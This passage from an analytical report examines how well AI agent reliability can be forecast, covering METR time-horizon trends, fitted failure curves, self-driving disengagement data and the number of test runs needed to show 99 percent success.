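 

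Errors in the human times affect the trend much less than they affect the horizons. On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14 percent, and a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At a 4-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals about 5 months of progress.

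A 10 percent error in the doubling time leads to a much larger error in a two-year forecast. Horizons grow 64-fold if they double every 4 months, but 102-fold if they double every 3.6 months and 44-fold if they double every 4.4 months.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for the longest tasks would be shorter than a typical professional needs, and progress would look slower than it is. For example, if recorded time grew as the 0.9 power of true time, a measured doubling time of 4 months would correspond to a true doubling time of 3.6 months.

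### What the early trend predicted for 2026

A simple backtest extends the 59-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on METR's chart in early 2025, forward from February 2025. The table uses doubling times of 7 months and 4 months, the second of which METR had already raised as a possible acceleration in 2024. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal's news report.

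| Date and model | Forecast, 7-month doubling | Forecast, 4-month doubling | Reported horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.2 hours | 7.9 hours | 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 4.3 hours | 13 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |
| November 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 7.9 hours | 37 hours | about 40 hours, no interval |

The 7-month forecasts are too low by a factor of about 4 or 5, and the first two fall below the confidence intervals. If the starting horizon had been twice as long, both would have been just inside the intervals. The 4-month forecasts are much closer, though the last comparison is rough because it uses a new suite.

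The last two columns of forecasts imply different failure rates for an 8-hour task. With a constant hazard, a horizon of 7.9 hours means about a 50 percent chance of failure, and a horizon of 40 hours means 13 percent. Someone who extrapolated the long-run trend in early 2025 would have expected almost four times as many failures on such tasks as the reported horizon implies.

The 4-month rate looks like the better choice partly because of hindsight. In early 2025 a forecaster had to choose between a rate supported by six years of data and one supported by about one year's. Software developers have the same problem when several growth models fit their failure log but give very different release dates.

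Updating a forecast's starting point helps even if the growth rate is wrong. In January 2026, Cotra noted that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, that rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Extending the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives less than 9 hours. Cotra allowed for a possible acceleration and forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

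Cotra abandoned this forecast in March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra now expected agents to reach time horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's, if that could be measured. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to the 3.6 months that METR later reported.

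November's figure of about 40 hours is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the revised forecast. But it was measured on different tasks, so we can't use it to judge which forecast was better. For the same reason, we shouldn't calculate a growth rate from 12 hours on the old suite and 40 on the new one. That would give a doubling time of about 5 months, which contradicts the 3.6 months in METR's update.

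Cotra also gives a reason why progress might become faster than the trend. People can rarely divide a 1-hour debugging task among several workers, but they routinely divide projects that take months. If all very long projects were collections of shorter tasks, agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A growth curve fitted to shorter tasks would not predict such a change.

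### Different work improves at different rates

In software reliability, a growth model's forecast applies only to the operational profile, or mix of uses, under which the data were collected. METR's successive task suites have different profiles. Newsroom America reports that progress on the newest suite continued exponentially for some abilities, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one new task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

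METR compared domains using nine existing benchmarks, with horizons from roughly the first half of 2025. Software, science questions and maths contests had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, doubling every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, so they were about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's driving software doubled about every 20 months. Under a constant-hazard model, that would reduce its failure rate by about a third in a year, while a 4-month doubling time would reduce it by seven eighths.

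METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. The evidence is noisy, because many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and some reported only an overall score, so METR had to assume how steeply success fell with task length. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks where they expect rapid progress. A time horizon also isn't always meaningful. In video benchmarks, video length barely predicted whether a model would answer correctly.

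If failure rates in different domains fall exponentially at different speeds, the overall failure rate doesn't follow an exponential trend. Suppose an agent fails 20 percent of coding tasks and 20 percent of judgement tasks, and the coding rate halves every 4 months while the judgement rate halves every 20. After two years, the agent fails 0.3 percent of coding tasks and 8.7 percent of judgement tasks. A user whose tasks are 90 percent coding sees an overall failure rate of 1.2 percent, while a user whose tasks are 10 percent coding sees 7.9 percent.

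The first user's failure rate initially halves every 4.3 months, but after two years halving takes about 10 months. This happens because judgement tasks come to account for most of the remaining failures, even though progress hasn't slowed in either kind of work. Rare faults similarly account for most of the failures left in a program after developers have removed the frequent ones.

Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, makes the general argument that a failure rate belongs to a system and its user together. For a program that always responds in the same way to the same request x, the chance of failure on the next request is

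sum over all x of P(x) × F(x)

where P(x) is how often the user makes request x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on it and 0 otherwise. For a language model, F(x) would be a probability. An upgrade changes F, but its benefit depends on P, so the same upgrade can help one user and harm another.

Xingyu Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. Debug testing is like driving practice, where an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing is like the driving test. Difficult benchmarks are closer to debug testing, but their results can still support a reliability estimate if assessors know how often each kind of task occurs in use and weight the results accordingly. Zhao's article proposes a research programme and includes no new data from deployed systems, so it doesn't show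 how much the results of the two kinds of testing differ.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use of AI to calculate that extrapolated METR horizons at 80 percent success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap is about 20 months of progress at a 4-month doubling time. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts, so the operational profile (the mix of tasks in actual use) may affect how fast the horizon grows as well as how long it is.

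However, the METR horizons in Naam's comparison are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured directly. Horizons at 80 percent success are also particularly sensitive to the choice of curve. The ratios are good evidence that benchmark horizons don't transfer directly to research work inside companies, but weak evidence of the exact size of the gap.

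### Growth models fitted to AI systems

The clearest direct applications involve self-driving cars. California requires companies to report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode during a test on public roads. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of them from December 2017 to November 2019. For each manufacturer, they modelled the expected number in month t as

e^(α + βt) × miles driven that month

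The rate per mile therefore changes exponentially with calendar time, as in the Goel-Okumoto curve, with β in place of −b. A negative β means improvement. The data record how far each fleet drove, so the result is a failure rate, unlike METR's trend. The intervals below are calculated from the estimates and standard errors that Pan and colleagues report.

| Manufacturer | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
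|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise's rate halved about every 10 months and Pony AI's about every 5. The data don't establish any change for Waymo or Zoox. Waymo still had the lowest rate of the four, so a flat trend doesn't mean a car is unreliable. Zoox had driven only about 98,000 miles, too few to measure a trend well.

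The disengagements were not independent. Their variance was twice what a Poisson distribution implies for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. Pan and colleagues widened the intervals to allow for this. Without the correction, Waymo would have appeared to be improving slightly.

The model works by month, not by software version, so it can't show which update helped. Changes in routes or the fleet could also produce a trend. Counting disengagements is also different from counting crashes, because a safety driver may take over unnecessarily or fail to take over when the car does something dangerous.

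Pan and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Min and colleagues (2022), which fitted several growth curves, including Musa-Okumoto, to individual vehicles. It too found improvement for some manufacturers. Faddi and colleagues (2025) repeatedly retrained an image classifier while attacking it with altered images, and fitted growth models to its errors. The growth models tracked the errors better when they included the attack's type and strength. But the classifier's accuracy sometimes fell and then recovered during retraining, which a growth model that assumes perfect repair can't represent.

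No one appears to have fitted a software reliability growth model to successive versions of a language-model agent. Pan and colleagues say the necessary records don't yet exist. Collections of AI incidents describe what went wrong, but not how many tasks the agents attempted without an incident. A usable log would record every failure along with the amount of work done, in task-hours or tool calls, and the versions of the model, tools, memory and permissions in use.

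With such a log, an organisation could treat each upgrade as a repair and compare failure rates before and after it on its own mix of tasks. It could then adapt Christenson's forecasting method from AT&T, using earlier upgrades to estimate how much the failure rate usually changes and a short trial of the new version to estimate the current rate. This would work only if the change were fairly similar in size from one upgrade to the next, as it was for AT&T's telephone software.

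## How well can 99 percent reliability be forecast?

A company might want an agent to succeed at least 99 times in 100 before letting it issue refunds or change a database unsupervised. METR publishes time horizons only at 50 and 80 percent success, so forecasters have to extend a fitted curve to reach 99 percent. Curves that nearly agree in the middle of the range of success rates give very different horizons at 99 percent.

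### One agent, three curves

The success rate of an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours might follow a constant-hazard curve, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, or a log-logistic curve. For a fair comparison, the Weibull and log-logistic curves should be equally steep at 16 hours. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the Weibull curve falls there at a rate of κ × ln(2)/2 and the log-logistic curve at β/4, so the rates are equal when β = 2 × ln(2) × κ, or 0.83.

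If h is the 50 percent horizon, the horizon at success rate p is

- constant hazard: h × ln(1/p)/ln(2)
- Weibull: h × (ln(1/p)/ln(2))^(1/κ)
- log-logistic: h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

For p = 0.99, the first formula multiplies 16 hours by 0.0145, which gives a horizon of 14 minutes. The Weibull formula raises 0.0145 to the power 1/0.6, so the multiplier is 0.00086 and the horizon is 50 seconds. The log-logistic multiplier is (1/99)^(1/0.83), or 0.0039, which gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes.

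| | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent horizon | 5.2 hours | 3.0 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90 percent horizon | 2.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99 percent horizon | 14 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9 percent horizon | 83 seconds | 14 seconds | 1 second |
| Success on 64-hour tasks | 6% | 24% | 20% |

The longest and shortest estimates differ by a factor of about 2 at 80 percent reliability and 17 at 99 percent. For short tasks, cutting the failure rate to a tenth requires making tasks 10 times shorter under a constant hazard, 16 times under the log-logistic curve and 46 times under the Weibull curve.

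The log-logistic 99 percent horizon here is 4.6 times the Weibull one, whereas Ord reported a twentyfold gap. Ord's figure comes from Hamilton (2026), who fitted each curve to METR's results separately, so the two curves could differ in steepness at the midpoint. With the same 50 percent horizon, a Weibull shape κ of 0.6 and a log-logistic slope β of 1.1 give an 18-fold gap. Log-logistic slopes near 1.1 did occur in METR's older data, for o3 and GPT-5. On Time Horizon 1.1, only one of the 20 models that Zhao analysed had a slope above 1, so with κ at 0.6 the gap would usually be smaller.

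### How long until 99 percent?

If horizons keep doubling and the curve keeps its shape, the 99 percent horizon will eventually reach today's 50 percent horizon. Under a constant hazard, it must become 69 times as long, which takes 6.1 doublings. The 99 percent horizon starts out shorter under the other curves, so more doublings are required.

| | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
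|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 6.1 | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| Delay if horizons double every 7 months | 43 months | 56 months | 71 months |
| Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | 22 months | 29 months | 37 months |

These delays are for 99 percent success on 16-hour tasks. For 1-hour tasks at the shorter doubling time, the delay would be about 8 months with a constant hazard, 14 months with the log-logistic curve and 22 months with the Weibull.

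The 37-month delay would change if later versions had a different curve shape. If κ rose from 0.6 to 0.7, it would shrink by about five months. Hamilton found no clear trend in κ as models improved, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow much as the 50 and 80 percent horizons have. But those two horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so their similar growth is weak evidence about 99 percent. Rabanser and colleagues found that their overall reliability measure barely improved over 24 months of model releases, even as accuracy rose. They didn't measure 99 percent horizons, but their result is a reason to doubt that reliability automatically keeps pace with average success.

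### A typical task or a random one

A 99 percent success rate can describe a task of average difficulty for its length or a randomly chosen task of that length. Jonas Moss's February 2026 model, which gives each METR task its own difficulty, can estimate both. Zhao notes that allowing for differences in difficulty moved the 80 percent horizon by about an order of magnitude. Moss's figure of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is for randomly chosen tasks, and the estimate for tasks of average difficulty was 21 minutes.

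In Moss's model, the two definitions agree at 50 percent success, where the effects of unusually easy and unusually hard tasks cancel out. At 80 percent these effects don't cancel, because an easy task can raise the success rate by at most 20 points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80. The size of the gap is uncertain, since the similar analysis mentioned earlier produced much longer 80 percent horizons.

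At 99 percent, a few hard tasks matter even more. Suppose an agent always fails on 2 percent of 10-minute tasks and succeeds 99.9 percent of the time on the rest. Its success rate is 99.9 percent on a typical task but only 97.9 percent on a random one. If 2 percent of tasks at every length are impossible for the agent, it has no 99 percent horizon for random tasks.

A company that gives an agent a constant stream of new jobs needs to know the agent's average success rate over random tasks. If the company runs the same job every night, it needs the success rate on that job, which may be far above or below the average.

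### How much the fitted curve matters

Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR on modelling choices doesn't give 99 percent horizons, but we can calculate them from its 50 and 80 percent horizons and the formula for each curve. The table shows these 99 percent horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, with and without the note's correction for errors in the human times.

| Curve | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, corrected | Implied 99% horizon, corrected | Implied 99% horizon, uncorrected |
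|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, own slope | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 71 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Log-logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 60 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Log-logistic, slope shared by all AIs | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 41 seconds | 8 seconds |

The estimates of the 99 percent horizon differ by a factor of about 15 without the correction and about 3 with it, but the correction is very uncertain. A constant hazard with a 12-hour half-life would give a 99 percent horizon of 10 minutes, well above every figure in the table.

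The shared slope is the best-supported choice. It gave the most accurate predictions for task families left out of the fit, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it beat METR's usual regression on 11 of their 12 measures. The choice matters because a small error in the slope has a large effect at 99 percent reliability.

But these tests mostly measure how well a curve predicts success rates far from 99 percent. Nguyen and Fithian also used a score that focuses on one success rate. At 99 percent, a curve would get 0.99 penalty points for each failure on a task where it predicted more than 99 percent success, and 0.01 for each success on a task where it predicted less. Their 12 measures include this score only around 50 and 80 percent. They also plotted it across the range of success rates, but at 99 percent the comparison between curves would depend on a handful of failures.

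Results on long tasks also affect the estimate for very short ones. When Barry left out METR's public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on the long machine learning problems among them. The implied 99 percent horizon stayed at about 20 seconds because the curve also became steeper. Had the slope stayed the same, the 99 percent horizon would have fallen by 40 percent.

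### Why METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon

METR stops at 80 percent for several reasons. An accurate 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes human times harder to measure reliably. The result would also depend more on the choice of method and on any broken tasks.

METR's existing task suite is also poorly suited to measuring such short horizons. Estimates of the 16-hour agent's 99 percent horizon run from 50 seconds to 14 minutes. Near the bottom of that range, the tasks change from single-step questions to work in a computer environment. The estimates above 2 minutes fall where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Suppose an agent succeeded on 99.1 percent of 2-minute tasks and 98.9 percent of 30-minute tasks. Its 99 percent horizon would lie between those lengths,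 and a change of 0.2 percentage points in its success rates could move the horizon from one end to the other.

### How many test runs does 99 percent require?

An alternative to extending a curve is to test the agent at the task length that matters. If its true success rate is p, it succeeds in n independent runs with probability p^n. For p = 0.99, this probability falls to 5 percent at n = 299. An agent that succeeds in all of about 300 runs has therefore shown, with 95 percent confidence, that it is at least 99 percent reliable. The general formula is

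n = ln(0.05)/ln(p), or roughly 3/(1 − p)

Showing 99 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 runs if none fail, about 473 if one fails and about 628 if two fail. Showing 99.9 percent reliability at the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs with no failures.

A good agent can easily fail the shortest version of the test, which requires 299 runs without a failure. An agent that is 99.5 percent reliable passes it only 22 percent of the time, and one that is 99.9 percent reliable still fails it 26 percent of the time. Testers should therefore plan for more than 300 runs and decide in advance how many failures to allow.

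The runs also have to be independent for the claim being tested. Testers can repeat one job 300 times to show that an agent is reliable on that job, but they need about 300 different jobs to show that it is reliable on new ones, because runs of the same job tend to succeed or fail together. If runs were as strongly correlated as in the GPT-5 example, 300 runs spread over 50 tasks would provide only about as much evidence as 70 runs on separate tasks.

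METR's whole task suite is too small to establish 99 percent reliability. If an agent succeeded in every run of all 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and we treated the tasks as independent, that would rule out failure rates above 1.3 percent. Related tasks may fail together, and if we therefore counted only the 79 task families, it would rule out only rates above 3.7 percent. There is much less evidence for any single task length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had just 14 tasks in the range from 1 to 4 hours. Success on all 14 would rule out only failure rates above 19 percent.

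Unlike METR, a company testing an agent on its own work doesn't need to know how long each job takes a person. It needs a realistic sample of jobs and a reliable way to check the results. But each model upgrade can change the failure rate, and running 300 new jobs per version is a lot of work if new versions arrive every few months.

Testing can also help choose between the curves. For the 16-hour agent, the predicted failure rate on 14-minute tasks is 1 percent under a constant hazard, 2.9 percent on the log-logistic curve and 5.3 percent on the Weibull. If we knew the 50 percent horizon exactly, about 500 independent 14-minute tasks would usually be enough to tell the log-logistic curve from the Weibull. Rarer failures require far more tasks, and Hamilton estimated that failure rates around 0.01 percent would require more than 10,000 to 20,000.

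### What safety-critical software shows

Software engineers have already reached the limits of this kind of testing, at much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the calculation above requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running in parallel.

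Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also found that reliability growth models didn't remove the need for excessive testing. The Musa-Okumoto example from earlier shows why. Late in testing, the time needed to reach a given failure intensity is about 74 times the average gap between failures at that intensity. So if developers want no more than one failure per 1,000 tasks, they have to run about 74,000 tasks and fix the faults they find. Confirming the result with a separate test takes only another 3,000 tasks. Reliability would improve much faster under the Goel-Okumoto model, but the developers would still need the confirmation test to know whether that model was right.

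Combining agents doesn't avoid the problem either. If two agents each failed on 1 percent of tasks independently, both would fail on only 0.01 percent. Testing each agent separately would take about 300 runs, but showing directly that joint failures are that rare would take about 30,000 runs of the pair. Assuming independence would make those extra runs unnecessary, but Knight and Leveson showed that this assumption can be wrong.

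In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also published in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly found that the reliability required of critical software was often at or beyond the limit of what engineers could achieve, and even more often beyond what they could demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours or cycles prompted the 1993 paper. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that engineers can scientifically justify claiming as "relatively modest".

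A success rate of 99 percent per task is modest by that standard. Someone with enough suitable tasks can test it directly, at least when the tasks are short. Direct testing isn't practical for an agent that controls something where one failure in a million runs would be unacceptable.

### What earlier evidence can add

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose we start by considering every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After 298 successes and no failures, we should be 95 percent sure that the agent is at least 99 percent reliable. If earlier evidence is equivalent to 200 successful runs, another 98 successes with no failures are enough.

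The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give the earlier evidence. Suppose the previous version of the agent failed 10 times in 2,000 runs, which makes it about 99.5 percent reliable. Because the new version may behave differently, we might count each old run as a tenth of a new one. The old runs then count as 200 runs with one failure, and the new version needs 272 further successes to reach the same confidence, only 26 fewer than it would need without the old version's record.

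Confidence in a very low failure rate would have to come almost entirely from evidence gathered before the test runs. If we start by treating all failure rates as equally likely and then see 300 successes in a row, the chance that the next 300 runs also succeed is about 50 percent. After 3,000 successes in a row, the chance is about the same for the next 3,000 runs. A good record supports a forecast over a similar amount of future use, but claims about a million runs need other grounds, such as a proof that a program can't perform a certain action.

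### Broken tasks

A broken task is one that even a perfect agent would fail, perhaps because a file is missing or the scoring program rejects correct answers. If 1 percent of tasks are broken, no agent can score above 99 percent on average. If 0.5 percent of tasks at every length are broken, the 16-hour agent's measured 99 percent horizon falls from 14 minutes to 7 under a constant hazard, and from 50 seconds to 16 on the Weibull curve.

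This concern is realistic, since METR had to revise or remove many of its original tasks for version 1.1, though not all of them were impossible. Unexpected failures on easy tasks also flatten the whole fitted curve, so METR tried capping the predicted success rate at 99.5 percent. Research on human reliability suggested that cap, since it puts the failure rate on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. With the cap, the predicted success rate can't reach 99.9 percent, so there is no 99.9 percent horizon regardless of the data.

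Scoring errors can also hide failures. If an agent succeeds on 98 percent of tasks and the scoring program marks half of the failed tasks as successes, the agent will appear to be 99 percent reliable.

An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time fails about three times in 300 runs, which is few enough for people to examine each failure. Reviewers should check a sample of the successes by the same standard, because removing only the unfair failures makes the agent look better than it is. They also shouldn't discard tasks just because every agent passes them or every agent fails them. In simulations based on METR's data, Zhao found that this filtering distorted the estimated shape of the hazard within tasks.

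### Making the forecast

1. Decide what the 99 percent refers to. It could be success on a new task from a particular mix of work, or on one task that the agent will repeat. Specify the task length and the agent version as well.

2. Fit several curves to the same results, including a constant hazard, a Weibull curve and a log-logistic curve with a shared slope. Compare their predictions on task families left out of the fit, especially short tasks where the predicted success rate is above 95 percent.

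3. Use many different tasks and run each one a few times. The repeated runs show how far success depends on the task and how far on chance. When calculating uncertainty, resample whole task families, so that related tasks and repeated runs don't count as independent evidence.

4. Record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, such as after the first 15 minutes of human work. Zhao also recommends building tasks of different lengths that begin with the same work, and running some of them at two lengths. If the shared beginning is equally hard at both lengths, long runs also provide evidence about short tasks. If it is harder in the longer version, as in Zhao's arithmetic experiments, short tasks need their own tests.

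5. Run a separate test at the task length that matters, with at least 300 independent runs for a claim of 99 percent. Check every failure and some of the successes by hand.

6. Publish the horizon from each curve and the number of test runs behind it. For the 16-hour agent, that would mean an 80 percent horizon of 2.4 to 5.2 hours and a 99 percent horizon of 50 seconds to 14 minutes, labelled as an extrapolation until someone has run the test in step 5.
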